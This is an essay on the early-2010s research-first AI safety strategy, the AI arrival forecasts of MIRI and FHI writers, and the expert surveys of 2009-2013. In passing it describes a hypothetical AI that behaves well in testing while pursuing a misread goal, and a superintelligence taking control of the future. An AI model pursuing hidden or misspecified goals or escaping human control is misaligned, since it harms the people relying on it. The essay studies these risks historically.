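# Long AI timelines and the research-first strategy of the early 2010s

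## The strategy and the time it assumed

Between about 2010 and 2014, a small community of writers and researchers feared that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could destroy humanity, and they settled on what can be called a research-first strategy. They would research how to make such an AI safe, hoping to finish before anyone built human-level AI, meaning a machine that matches humans at nearly all intellectual work. For the most part, they did not try to halt AI development. The plan needed time, because a small field can train people and discard its first mistakes in forty years but probably not in five. It therefore matters when these writers expected human-level AI and whether they were relying on those dates.

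Most of the early writing came from two organisations. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, founded one of them, the American nonprofit Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, in July 2000 with Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* gives its first official mission as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", so the founders originally meant to build such an AI themselves. The institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, in 2013. It did little technical research for most of its history. According to Open Philanthropy's transcript of an October 2013 meeting, *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, Luke Muehlhauser, its executive director from 2011, explained that strategy research, community-building and rationality training had kept the staff busy until other groups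 took over that work. He also said that he had turned to technical work himself at the start of that year.

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, under the philosopher Nick Bostrom, had a wider subject: existential risks, which Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, defined as risks that threaten the entire future of humanity. AI ranked high among these risks, along with engineered diseases and nuclear war, but FHI's members were less sure of the danger than Yudkowsky was. In a comment on *AI Risk and Opportunity* (2012), the opening post of Muehlhauser's series on strategy, a person with ties to FHI recalled that his colleagues' estimates for the separate steps towards an AI catastrophe multiplied out to between 10 and 20%.

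### What they feared, and Friendly AI

They worried about an AI good enough at AI research to improve its own design, and then to use the better design to improve itself again. They called this an intelligence explosion. The resulting AI could become far more capable than humans, and the future would then depend on its goals.

One of Yudkowsky's illustrations was an AI that makes people happy by making them smile. It works well until it is powerful enough to produce smiles directly, and then it covers the universe with smiling faces. He presented this example at the October 2013 meeting. According to MIRI's (2014) published summary, two guests found the whole class of failures implausible: Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student in computer science at Stanford, and Dario Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics there and later a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. They thought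 an AI that capable would have to know the difference between smiles and happiness. Yudkowsky agreed that it would. In his story the programmers are confused, because they saw the AI behave well ten thousand times and took this as evidence about its goal.

Yudkowsky's remedy was Friendly AI, the early term for both an AI with stable goals that are good for humans and the research meant to make one possible. In the transcript, he estimated that about 10% of the work was getting right the rule by which the AI works out what to value, and 90% was everything else needed for that rule to keep working while the AI rewrites itself. He worried more about values than beliefs because an AI with a false belief makes bad predictions and can notice them, but nothing it observes would correct an error in its values.

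### Differential intellectual progress

Muehlhauser and his colleague Anna Salamon named the research-first idea "differential intellectual progress" in a book chapter, *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012). The term means putting intellectual progress that reduces risk ahead of progress that increases it. For AI, they wanted work on safety to outpace work on capability, so that the first superhuman AI would be safe. They took the idea from Bostrom's principle of differential technological development (2002), under which societies should hold back dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, and widened it to include non-technological problems in philosophy and decision theory.

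*Differential intellectual progress*, an undated wiki entry on the term, argues that safety needs a head start because building a Friendly AI requires both knowing how to build a general AI and having a theory of friendliness, while building an unfriendly one requires only the first. Any advance in general AI therefore brings unfriendly AI nearer, but it brings Friendly AI nearer only if the theory keeps up.

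The principle allows for holding back capability as well as speeding up safety, and Bostrom's version mentions both. Participants in a workshop after the institute's 2011 conference asked how hard it would be to stabilise the world so that people could "work on Friendly AI slowly", a question Muehlhauser copied into *AI Risk and Opportunity*. Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser even wondered whether economic growth was bad on balance. In January 2014 they told Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell that more money and more people speed up capability research more easily than safety research, though they were much less sure of this than of their main views (MIRI, *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky*, 2014). But the early writers mostly lacked a practical way to slow AI development. The FHI-linked commenter thought that attempts to stop people building dangerous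 AI were unlikely to succeed, and a reader of the 2012 chapter in draft warned that a group which gave up the technology alone would only hand the lead to others.

### The clock

The strategy's aim is for safe AI to come first, and outpacing the rest of AI research may not be enough to achieve that. A safety field that moves twice as fast as the rest of AI still finishes later if it has three times as far to go. Let the arrival time, T, be the number of years from now until human-level AI, and the research time, S, be the number of years until safety research is good enough for someone to use. The strategy can work only if S is shorter than T. Even then it may not work, since whoever builds the AI also has to use the research.

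In a January 2014 conversation, MIRI's Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser said they expected a global catastrophe if smarter-than-human AI was figured out before Friendliness. Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, had a similar worry. In *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* (2013), he feared that very powerful AI would arrive before society had worked out how to use it well. He wanted to calm the arms race partly to give developers more time to plan. He thought AIs built in a hurry were less likely to include safety measures.

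The deadline for the research may also fall earlier than T. Yudkowsky told the October 2013 meeting that he had never held out much hope of approaching some random AI project "30 years from now" with results that would make its system safe. He thought the builders would have to work with safety in mind from the ground up. If he was right, the research has to be ready when the winning project picks its basic design, which could be years before the machine reaches human level. Steinhardt disagreed. He said that the more technical work people do on safety, the later they can add it, while building it in from the start takes the least technical work but much more persuasion. On his view, then, more research could move the deadline part of the way back toward T.

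Karnofsky raised a different doubt at the same meeting. He thought many of the hardest problems, if they turned out to matter, would be best solved later, when researchers would have more advanced AI tools. Yudkowsky replied that development might go faster than anyone liked, leaving no time to use much better tools once they existed. He also wasn't sure anyone could build AIs that were so helpful on these problems and still safe. They disagreed partly about how long the gap between useful AI and dangerous AI would be, though neither gave a number in MIRI's summary. Karnofsky's plan needs a long gap, so if the last steps go quickly, it could fail even with human-level AI a century away.

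### What a timeline is

In this field, a "timeline" is a person's expectation of when human-level AI will arrive. Since nobody knows the date, a timeline is best stated as a set of probabilities, such as the chance that it arrives by 2025, the chance that it arrives by 2050, and the chance that it never arrives.

Readers complained about this at the time. Muehlhauser had posted the chapter for comments (*Draft of Muehlhauser & Salamon, ‘Intelligence Explosion’*), and its section on timing ended with "a significant probability that AI will be created this century". One reader objected that Muehlhauser and Salamon could surely do better, ideally with a probability density function, a curve showing how likely each year is. Another, who had never read an article on AI before, could not see how the conclusion followed from what came before it. "Significant" could mean 10% or 90%, and "this century"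 includes both 2020 and 2095, which are very different deadlines for a research programme.

The curve is usually summarized by its median, the year by which a person thinks arrival is as likely as not, but people with the same median can have very different curves. Suppose that in 2012 two people both give a median of 2045. One is nearly certain that AI will arrive between 2035 and 2055. The other sees a 10% chance that it will arrive within ten years and a 25% chance that it will arrive after 2100. They should view a twenty-year research plan quite differently, because the first can be confident that it will finish in time, while the second has to accept a real chance that it won't. The median is also not the same as the year in which a person thinks AI is most likely to arrive, and half of that person's probability lies before it.

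The median of a survey is the middle answer among the people who replied. If each of them named the year by which they saw an even chance of AI arriving, the median is the typical respondent's estimate of that year. It does not measure how unsure any of them were.

The most important part of a timeline forecast for the research-first strategy is the chance that AI arrives before the research is done. A late median arrival date is good news only to the extent that it comes with a small chance of early arrival, which it usually but not always does.

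### Did anyone say there was time?

A natural explanation for the research-first strategy is that its proponents thought AI was decades away, so they believed there was time for research and saw no need to slow AI down. How much of this reasoning did they state themselves?

In their 2012 chapter, Muehlhauser and Salamon argued from wide uncertainty about when AI would arrive and never claimed that it was far off. If anything, their case for funding safety research leans the other way. A reader of their draft suggested they might say that anyone who declines to pay for the research is in effect betting that AI is still distant, while anyone who pays for it is allowing that AI could be close. A defender of the strategy needs the possibility that AI comes soon as a reason to start the research, and the possibility that it comes late as a reason to hope to finish it. Muehlhauser and Salamon do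 not make the second argument, so the defender has to add it.

Muehlhauser did not appeal to dates either when he explained MIRI's turn to technical research. He said that nobody else was going to do it, and that some strategic questions could only be answered by people who tried to solve the technical problems. He also said that technical work attracted stronger thinkers and was taken more seriously in universities. These reasons would hold whether AI was twenty years away or eighty. Yudkowsky's "30 years from now" was a passing remark, and it would be a mistake to treat it as a forecast.

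Some people in the discussion openly doubted that there was time. The FHI-linked commenter of 2012 said that his main disagreement with the Singularity Institute was that he thought Friendly AI "unlikely to be implementable on time", and he wanted to look for other routes. The first reply was to ask who at the institute thought otherwise. The person replying also expected current research to fail, probably, and still judged it as valuable as the alternatives, since those looked no more promising. This is a defence of research first that does without the comfortable premise. It needs only some chance of finishing, and the lack of anything better to do. (MIRI did eventually give up on the premise: MIRI (2024) thought it very unlikely that the field would make progress quickly enough.)

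In July 2014, Toby Ord, a philosopher at FHI, explicitly linked timelines to strategy in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord 2014). He started from a recent FHI survey in which the median expert gave an even chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, or by 2050 among the most prominent researchers. Ord took this to mean "something like 25 to 35 years" before most of the risk, which he called a long time. At that distance, he argued, people are nearsighted. Someone who works on a specific danger now may pick the wrong danger or the wrong approach, do what others would have done anyway, or do slowly what later tools will make easy. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done now had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, while work on growing the movement or correcting its course could be worth ten times as much. Ord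 concluded that the next decade should go mainly to building the movement and setting its direction, with more of the direct research in the decades after.

Ord's essay is good evidence that survey medians shaped strategic thinking at FHI by 2014. It is weaker evidence that long timelines led people to choose research over a halt to AI development, because Ord used the long timeline to decide when to do the research and did not discuss a halt. His advice also depended more on a long timeline than MIRI's did, since delaying most of the direct work by ten years leaves less time to finish it. Ord saw part of this problem. He allowed that deep research might need a long chain of steps and therefore an early start, but he was less certain about this than about any other consideration he listed.

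Ord then added a postscript about a point raised by Owen Cotton-Barratt, another Oxford researcher. If AI came early, few people would have worked on its safety by then, so each extra hour of work would count for more. This is a reason to do some direct research sooner than the median suggests, as a hedge, and Ord accepted that the effect could be large. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) argues more generally that, other things being equal, people should prefer earlier work and work on risks that might come early. How much weight the hedge deserves depends on how likely AI is to come early, which can't be determined from a median of 2040 or 2050 alone.

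## The dates early AI risk writers gave, and how they reached them

The people best placed to estimate the chance of AI arriving early were reluctant to give dates at all. Between 2009 and 2014, most of what they published on timing was about how little anyone knew. They gave numbers mainly in asides and online comments, and their estimates differ by decades. Yudkowsky's estimate, the most important for the research-first strategy, was fairly early.

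### One to ten decades, or a few thousand years

In 2009 Yudkowsky recorded a video dialogue with Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at MIT. Yudkowsky said it seemed obvious to him that within the next one to ten decades people would build an AI smart enough to improve itself, and that it would become a superintelligence, far beyond any human. Aaronson accepted most of this. He saw no reason in principle why computers should not one day be to humans as humans are to ants. His main disagreement was about the time scale, and "a few thousand years" seemed more reasonable to him.

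Muehlhauser opened *When Will AI Be Created?*, an essay published by MIRI in 2013, with this exchange because the two answers call for very different policies. If there is a good chance that AI will take control of the course of history within several decades, people should start working to make that go well. If they can be pretty confident that it is thousands of years away, they can attend to other priorities for now.

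Yudkowsky thought the event would obviously happen between about 2019 and about 2109, but this range doesn't show where he put most of his probability. A research programme would barely have had time to recruit a field in ten years, while in a hundred it could have spanned several generations of researchers.

### Muehlhauser's 70% rule

In 2013, Muehlhauser thought it unreasonable to be 70% confident either that AI was less than 30 years away or that it was more than 100 years away. Anyone that confident, he wrote, "is pretending to know too much".

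The rule still excludes some views that people held. The journalist Kevin Drum had just predicted machines as smart as humans by 2040, 27 years away, and under the rule he could hold that view only if he was less than 70% sure of it. Aaronson could keep a few thousand years as his best guess, but he would have to allow more than a 30% chance that AI would arrive within the century.

Muehlhauser's rule still permits very different forecasts. Someone following it could give AI a 60% chance of arriving by 2043 and a 10% chance of taking more than a century, or could instead put the chance of its taking more than a century at 65%. The rule even permits a 69% chance of AI within five years, because it sets a single limit for the whole of the first 30 years. It therefore barely constrains the chance of AI arriving within ten or twenty years, which is the figure that matters most for a research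 plan of that length.

The rule is more useful to the research-first strategy when restated as minimum probabilities. Anyone who accepts it must give more than a 30% chance to AI taking at least 30 more years, and more than a 30% chance to AI arriving within 100 years. A defender of the strategy needs roughly these two possibilities, a late arrival and an early one. Muehlhauser did not draw this conclusion himself. He also admitted that he had not explained his reasoning in much detail, and the 70% threshold for "confident" was his own choice.

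Muehlhauser expressed a firmer view in passing. In a survey from the early 1970s, AI researchers' most common answer for when adult-human-level AI would arrive was more than 50 years. Muehlhauser noted that they would turn out to be right, "assuming (as most people do)" that AI would not arrive by 2023. The assumption held, but it shows how safe the next ten years felt in 2013, even to someone whose formal position was deep uncertainty and who ran an organisation that existed because of the danger from AI.

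### The methods they distrusted

The most popular way to forecast when AI would arrive was to extrapolate trends in computer hardware. Moore's law, the regular growth in the amount of computing that a dollar buys, had held for decades, so a forecaster could estimate the computing power of a brain and project the year when machines would match it. Hans Moravec did this in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He used what was then known about the visual cortex to estimate the brain's computing power at about a hundred teraflops, or a hundred trillion calculations a second. Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), pointed out that supercomputers had reached that speed in 2008, several years ahead of Moravec's schedule, but no human-level AI had appeared. He added that even if hardware were the main obstacle, nobody knew how much was needed, and "a predictable number times an unpredictable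 number is an unpredictable number".

The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge had also based his 1993 forecast on hardware. According to Muehlhauser's MIRI essay, when Vinge reprinted the article ten years later, he conceded that the hardware might arrive without the software. Muehlhauser and Salamon made one exception, for whole brain emulation, which is scanning a brain and running a copy of it as software. In that case the program in a sense already exists, and much of the remaining work is scaling up. But as of 2013 nobody had emulated even the tiny roundworm *C. elegans*, and Muehlhauser expected the neuroscience to be less predictable than the hardware.

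A second approach is to count the human abilities that machines have already mastered and estimate how fast they are catching up on the rest. Muehlhauser objected that nobody knows how to divide human ability into countable parts or how much each part matters. Progress in software is also uneven, with large gains in some areas and hardly any in others. In 1988, a computer would have needed 82 years to solve a certain production-planning problem, but by 2003 a computer could solve it in about a minute. Better algorithms made the solution roughly 43,000 times faster, while faster processors contributed a speedup of only about 1,000 times.

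Muehlhauser used an example from mathematics to show how hard it is to predict when a problem will be solved. In the early 1920s David Hilbert reportedly told an audience that they would probably all live to see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, that some would see Fermat's last theorem proved, and that none would see a proof that 2^√2 is transcendental. Mathematicians proved the last of these within a few years and Fermat's theorem in 1994, but the Riemann hypothesis was still open when Muehlhauser wrote. If AI needs new mathematical insights, its date could be just as hard to guess, even for the leading expert.

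Some evidence does favor extrapolation, and Muehlhauser reported the best example. At the 1989 World Computer Chess Championship, David Levy asked participants when a program would beat the human world champion. One named the correct year, 1997. Thirteen guessed too early, twenty-eight guessed too late, including eleven who said 2010 or beyond, and one said never. Computer chess had been improving steadily for two decades, and people who extrapolated the trend, as Ray Kurzweil did in 1990, came very close. Extrapolating a good trend can therefore be more accurate than asking specialists. To forecast human-level AI this way, a forecaster would need a measure that improves predictably and a known score on it that would guarantee human-level AI. Muehlhauser knew of no such measure.

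He also listed events that could disrupt any trend. Progress could slow if Moore's law ended, if researchers had already made the easy discoveries, or if society collapsed. One version of Moore's law had already failed in 2004, when individual processors stopped getting much faster. Progress could speed up if neuroscientists made a breakthrough, if drugs or genetic selection made scientists smarter, or if a "Sputnik moment" set governments racing, as the Soviet satellite had in 1957. He was less confident that quantum computing would speed it up.

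Muehlhauser's list of factors that could slow AI included "disinclination", meaning human reluctance to build machines more powerful than humans. The philosopher David Chalmers and the AI theorist Marcus Hutter both thought this was the factor most likely to slow AI. Muehlhauser listed it with war and economic disaster as an event that might or might not happen, and did not discuss trying to bring it about. He therefore treated a slowdown as another reason the date was uncertain, though he could have treated it as an option.

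Some of the accelerators would have affected safety research as well as AI research. Drugs that made scientists cleverer would help researchers in both fields, and a breakthrough in neuroscience might help safety researchers work out what humans value. If AI arrived earlier for these reasons, safety researchers would have less time but would not necessarily make less progress.

### A coin tossed once a year

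People can assign probabilities to the arrival of human-level AI without knowing what would cause it. In their 2012 chapter, Muehlhauser and Salamon offered a simple method that treats each year since 1956, when the field of AI held its founding workshop, as a coin toss. Heads means that someone builds human-level AI that year. By 2012 the coin had come up tails 56 times in a row. The next step is to consider which probabilities of heads could plausibly produce that run.

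If AI had a 10% chance of arriving each year, the probability of 56 years without it would be 0.9^56, or about 0.3%. At 1% a year, the probability would be 0.99^56, or about 57%, which is roughly 200 times higher. The 56 years without AI are therefore strong evidence against the view that AI is easy and has a one in ten chance of arriving in any given year, but hardly any evidence against a small yearly chance. Even at 1% a year, the probability of AI within 30 years is 26%, and the median arrival date is about 2081.

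The next step is not in their chapter. To get a single forecast, a person has to say how plausible each possible coin was before the tossing began, which statisticians call a prior. The simplest choice is a uniform prior, under which every yearly chance from 0 to 100% was equally plausible at the start. The probability of a run of N tails, averaged over all those coins, is then 1/(N+1). For the 56 years up to 2012 this is 1/57, and for those years plus a further n it is 1/(57+n). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance of no AI in the next n years, given that there has been none so far:

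57 / (57 + n)

The chance that AI does not arrive within n years is 57/(57 + n). With n = 30 this is 57/87, or about 66%, so the chance of AI within 30 years is about 34%. The chance within ten years is about 15%, well above what Muehlhauser's aside about 2023 suggests. The formula falls to one half when n is 57, so the median date is 2069.

That date depends heavily on the choice of starting year and prior. Someone might start in 1950, when Alan Turing published his paper on machine intelligence, or might argue that computers were too weak for any attempt before about 1990 to count. The Jeffreys prior, a standard alternative, gives more weight to coins that almost never or almost always land heads. After 56 tails, most of the weight is on coins that almost never land heads.

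| Starting point and prior | AI within 30 years of 2012 | AI more than 100 years after 2012 | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1956, uniform | 34% | 36% | 2069 |
| 1950, uniform | 32% | 39% | 2075 |
| 1990, uniform | 57% | 19% | 2035 |
| 1956, Jeffreys | 19% | 60% | about 2180 |

The medians in the table are almost 150 years apart, although they all rest on the same information about AI. Every row also fits Muehlhauser's rule, which gives the rule some support. Someone who knows only the track record, and makes any of these choices, will not be 70% confident either that AI will come early or that it will come late.

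The coin model's most serious weakness is that it gives every year the same chance of success, so a year in the 1960s, when the field was tiny, counts the same as 2012. Its forecast would also be the same whether AI had made no progress or was close to the goal. Someone who thought each decade's work brought AI nearer should have let the yearly chance rise, which would have given earlier dates than the uniform rows from the 1950s. The model is best used as a check on people who claim to be sure, and is a poor guide to whether safety research had twenty years or sixty.

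### The medians they held

Yudkowsky agreed with Muehlhauser that nobody could predict closely when AI would arrive, and summarized his view as "I don't know which decade and you don't know either!" In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he wrote that everyone at MIRI would love to know how much time was left but saw no way of getting strong evidence about it. He expected that a careful formal model would show only that the answer depended on many unknowns and was itself unknown.

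But Yudkowsky also insisted that this kind of ignorance is still a set of probabilities, spread widely over decades. In the same passage he said his median was 45 years earlier than that of Carl Shulman, a researcher in the same circle. Both men had very wide ranges, but Yudkowsky still thought the gap was too large to ignore. A draft of the paper had included the dates, roughly 2035 for Yudkowsky and 2080 for Shulman. After a reader asked for the calculation behind 2035, Yudkowsky suggested removing the dates and leaving only the difference, and he published no calculation.

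The two men argued about the gap in online comments in 2013, and Shulman gave the fuller reasons. His median date for AI that could do almost anything a human can was near the end of the century, assuming that no catastrophe interrupted progress. He noted that people had already worked on AI for about 60 years with rapidly improving hardware, and he expected hardware progress to slow. Judging by the rate of improvement in games, speech, vision and navigation, he thought that even tasks far short of general intelligence needed decades more work. He also cited an informal survey by the economist Robin Hanson, who asked specialists how far their subfield of AI had come towards human level in the past 20 years. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, the notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, reports that most said 10% of the way or less. At a steady pace, that means 200 years or more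 from start to finish.

Yudkowsky replied mostly by listing what else he would have to believe if AI came as late as 2120 without any great disaster along the way. Moore's law would have stopped almost completely within 10 or 20 years, academic AI research would have stagnated, and the hopes for nanotechnology and forecasts for brain emulation would have been badly wrong. Shulman thought some of these quite likely. He pointed out that chip features would reach the size of atoms on about that schedule, which was a reasonable time for Moore's law to stop.

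Part of the disagreement may have come from dating different events. Yudkowsky was dating the start of an intelligence explosion, and his best guess in the 2013 paper was that an AI could set one off while it was still much worse at designing AI than a sped-up John von Neumann, the mathematician. That might happen before an AI matches humans at everything. But he expected the explosion to be fast, so on his view the two events would be close together, and the difference in definitions can't account for a 45-year gap.

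In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom relied on surveys of AI researchers in which the median date for human-level AI was 2040. He gave several reasons to expect such polls to be inaccurate, but concluded that they at least showed that human-level AI deserved attention. That conclusion doesn't depend on whether 2040 is right.

The readers of these writers expected AI later than Yudkowsky did. In 2011 LessWrong, the online forum that hosted much of the discussion, asked its readers for the date of the Singularity, a loose term for the point at which machine intelligence far surpasses human intelligence. The median answer among 1,090 respondents was 2080, up from 2067 in a smaller survey two years before. A quarter answered 2050 or earlier, and a quarter answered 2150 or later. The survey is evidence of opinion in the community and little else. The respondents' average age was 27, fewer than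 4% of them worked in AI, and the question didn't make clear how people who thought the Singularity might never happen should answer. But the figures show that a late-century date was ordinary in the community, and that Yudkowsky's 2035 was unusual there as well as in his exchange with Shulman.

### Near enough to matter

Yudkowsky's reaction to Shulman's median is the closest thing to a direct test of whether the research-first strategy rested on AI being far away. If it did, a later date should have pleased the strategy's supporters and made them more committed to the research. Yudkowsky said he would feel enormous relief if he believed the median. But he would also have put almost all of his current time and money into launching the Center for Applied Rationality, an organisation that teaches people to reason better, and written much more about biological catastrophes and climate change.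 He might have kept working on Friendly AI because he was suited to it, but he would have written mainly for his successors.

So for Yudkowsky, a longer timeline was a reason to do less safety research now. He was committed to doing it right away when his median estimate was only about 22 years off. Ord argued similarly at FHI in 2014 that a long timeline favored building the movement first. Muehlhauser's reading of the Aaronson exchange is the extreme case, in which a date thousands of years away removes any reason to work on AI. This reasoning also fits a suggestion by a reader of the 2012 chapter, who thought that funding safety research meant allowing that AI might come soon.

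The strategy therefore needed AI to arrive late enough for the research to finish but early enough to make the research worth starting. Yudkowsky argued in the 2013 paper that a quantity nobody can predict even roughly is unlikely to fall within a factor of three of some particular "sweet spot", so scenarios that need it to fall there are improbable from the outset. He didn't apply this argument to his own programme, but it would count against the whole plan if safety research needed 20 years and was worth starting only if AI was less than 60 years away.

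The upper limit is less strict than the lower one, however. If AI comes in 90 years, people who began research in 2012 will have done some of it clumsily or too soon, and could have spent the money better elsewhere, but their results will still exist when someone needs them. If AI comes in 15 years and the research needs 20, the strategy fails outright. This asymmetry is a good reason to start early when timelines are very uncertain, even for someone who doesn't believe AI is distant. But the asymmetry doesn't help the research finish on time if AI arrives near the early end of the range.

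## The expert surveys and their mid-century medians

Between 2009 and 2013, several researchers polled experts on when human-level AI would arrive. In most of the polls, the median respondent gave it a 50% chance of arriving by some year between 2035 and 2050. These answers were the closest thing to outside support for the belief that there was time for safety research. Ord and Bostrom both relied on one of the polls in 2014. How well the answers supported the research-first strategy depends on who the respondents were and how much probability they gave to years well before the median.

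### The polls of 2009 to 2013

In 2009 Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel gave a paper questionnaire to people at a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a label favoured by the small minority of AI researchers who try to build general AI directly. Twenty-one people filled it in, under their own names, and the response rate is unknown. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2016) reports that respondents saw an even chance that a machine would pass a nine-year-old's school exams by 2030. They gave the same chance that by 2040 one would pass the Turing test, in which a machine must converse well enough for a judge to take it for a human, and that by 2045 one would do research worthy of a Nobel Prize.

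Two years later Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, both at FHI, polled attendees of the Winter Intelligence Conference. They asked by what years respondents saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level machine intelligence, assuming no global catastrophe halted progress. Thirty-five people answered anonymously, a response rate of 41%. The median answers were 2028, 2050 and 2150.

Alexander Kruel interviewed people individually in 2011 and 2012, and their medians were earlier, at 2025, 2035 and 2070. Because he did not poll a defined group, there is no response rate for judging the answers.

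Vincent Müller, a philosopher of AI, ran the largest of these polls with Bostrom between November 2012 and the middle of 2013. They invited about 550 people to fill in an online form and received 170 replies. To avoid phrases such as "singularity" that respondents would associate with a particular camp, they coined the term high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI, and defined it as a machine "that can carry out most human professions at least as well as ...". Before asking for dates, they had respondents choose from a list the research approaches most likely to produce such a machine, so that people would think about what building one involves. Then they asked for the years by which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing, assuming that science continued without major disruption. Respondents could pick any year up to 5000 or tick "never".

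| Group | Replies | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, 2011 | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| AGI conferences in Oxford, 2012 | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 (10%) | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| The 100 most-cited living AI authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All four groups | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

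Some people belonged to more than one group, and Müller and Bostrom counted their replies once in each, so the last row represents slightly fewer than 170 people.

Two widely used summaries disagree about the figures for the most-cited authors. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace that collects evidence on the future of AI, lists 2022, 2040 and 2075 in the table on its page *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll*. Muehlhauser, who reviewed the evidence on timelines for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in 2016, lists 2024, 2050 and 2070. The paper reports the figures twice, and both times they match Muehlhauser's. The AI Impacts row is identical to the combined row beneath it, so someone probably copied the wrong line. The same table also gives the response rate for the philosophy conference as 43%, but 43 is the number of replies.

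The correction moves the median ten years later for the group whose answers deserve the most weight. Muehlhauser thought that every other survey then available had polled people who mostly weren't AI scientists, people already enthusiastic about human-level AI, or people chosen by no objective rule. None of these objections applied to the most-cited authors. He still learned little from the polls as a whole. Experts could have agreed that HLMI was at least a century away, and the polls showed that they didn't, but his own 70% range remained about 10 to 120 years.

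The survey answers date from 2012 and 2013, although the paper appeared as a book chapter in 2016 and a copy went online as recently as August 2025.

### Who answered

Selection bias distorts a poll's results when the people who answer differ from those who don't. In these polls, it mostly made the forecast dates earlier.

The choice of audience is the clearest case. The AGI conferences supplied 72 of the 170 replies, or 42%, and their median of 2040 is also the combined median. The medians of the other three groups lie between 2048 and 2050. The middle of the four medians, which counts each group equally, is 2049. People who attend AGI conferences have usually already decided that general AI is worth working on now, and people who think it is a century away are less likely to attend. The conference respondents also differed from senior AI researchers on how general AI would come about. Forty-six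 percent of them expected whole brain emulation to contribute, compared with none of the most-cited authors.

Surveys at different conferences could produce very different answers. In 2006 Dartmouth College held a meeting for the fiftieth anniversary of the workshop that founded the field. The audience included every living participant of the original workshop, along with graduate students funded by DARPA, the American defence research agency. The organisers asked for the earliest date at which machines would be able to simulate "learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". Of the 123 people who voted by wireless handset, 50 chose more than 50 years, 50 chose never, and 23 chose something sooner. Three years later the typical respondent at the AGI conference expected a machine to pass a Turing test within about 30 years. Some of this gap comes from the question, since simulating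 "every other aspect" of intelligence is harder than holding a conversation, but asking for the "earliest" date should have made the Dartmouth estimates earlier.

The early-1970s survey that Muehlhauser cited in 2013 is a better guide to what working researchers thought, because its respondents were not recruited from a movement for general AI. In 1972 Donald Michie, a British AI pioneer, asked 67 British and American computer scientists in or close to the field how many years it would take to build "computing exhibiting intelligence at adult human level". Müller and Bostrom give the results as percentages: none for 5 years, 1 for 10 years, 17 for 20 years, 19 for 50 years and 25 for more than 50. These add up to 62, not 100, so they may be head counts from the 67 people polled. If so, 40% of those who answered said more than 50 years, 31% said 50 and 27% said 20. This fits Grace's summary,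 quoted by Muehlhauser, that the respondents were "roughly divided between 20, 50, and more".

The largest group turned out to be right, as Muehlhauser had expected, and those who said 20 years were wrong by at least three decades. It is easy to read too much into this result, because Michie published very little about how he chose his respondents, and he asked them at a gloomy moment, when the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had just published a book-length attack on the field and James Lighthill's influential report on it was about to appear. The correct answer was also an easy one to give, since nobody who chose "more than 50 years" had to say how many more. Still, this was the one early poll with a less selected sample, and it produced later dates than the conference polls did.

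Refusals may have skewed the sample in the same direction as the choice of audience. Müller and Bostrom expected that people who thought the idea of HLMI was confused would not bother with the form. Dreyfus, a keynote speaker at the 2011 philosophy conference, refused and wrote back, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire". To test whether refusals mattered, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 non-respondents at random, 11 from the philosophy conference and 17 from the most-cited authors, and pressed them by personal email. Three responded. The two from the most-cited group gave dates for a 50% chance of HLMI about 25 years earlier than their group's median. The third person's date was later than the philosophy group's median but earlier than its mean. Müller and Bostrom concluded that they had found no support for the worry, but warned that the sample was tiny.

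That is a fair point, but the other 25 never replied, and someone who ignores three emails and a personal appeal is more likely to share Dreyfus's view than someone who eventually replies. About 15 of the 29 most-cited authors who replied put the even chance at 2050 or earlier. The share of the full hundred who held that view could therefore be anywhere from about 15%, if the other 71 would all have named later years, to about 86%, if they would all have named 2050 or earlier. Neither extreme is plausible, but a 29% response rate can't by itself rule out much of the range between them.

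The "never" answers add a smaller distortion. Seven respondents ticked "never" for the 50% mark and 28 for the 90% mark, and Müller and Bostrom left these answers out of their averages. If they also left them out of the medians, 2075 is the middle answer of the 142 people who named a year for the 90% mark. Counting the other 28 as later than any year would shift the middle from the 71st answer to the 85th, which would probably push the date past 2075. The effect on the 50% date would be slight. Nearly 18% of respondents also ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim" when asked about approaches, so some people who apparently thought HLMI unreachable still named a year by which it was as likely as not, and they can't have put much weight on that date.

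Even a poll of all AI researchers with a perfect response rate would lean somewhat early, because people who are optimistic about AI are more likely to make a career of it. Correcting for all these biases would move the median past 2040, to at least 2050 and perhaps much later. A later date would seem to favor a plan that needed decades of research.

### One chance in ten by 2022

The correction changes the early dates much less. The four groups' medians for a 10% chance all fall between 2020 and 2024. The Greek researchers gave both the earliest 10% date and the latest 90% date. Moving from the AGI conferences to the most-cited authors adds ten years to the median 50% date but only two to the 10% date. Enthusiasm for AGI wasn't the source of these early dates, because researchers with no stake in AGI gave them too.

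So the typical respondent in early 2013 gave HLMI an even chance of existing within 27 years and a one-in-ten chance of existing within nine. Ord based his essay on the later date, but a safety programme planned to last more than a decade also had to account for the earlier one.

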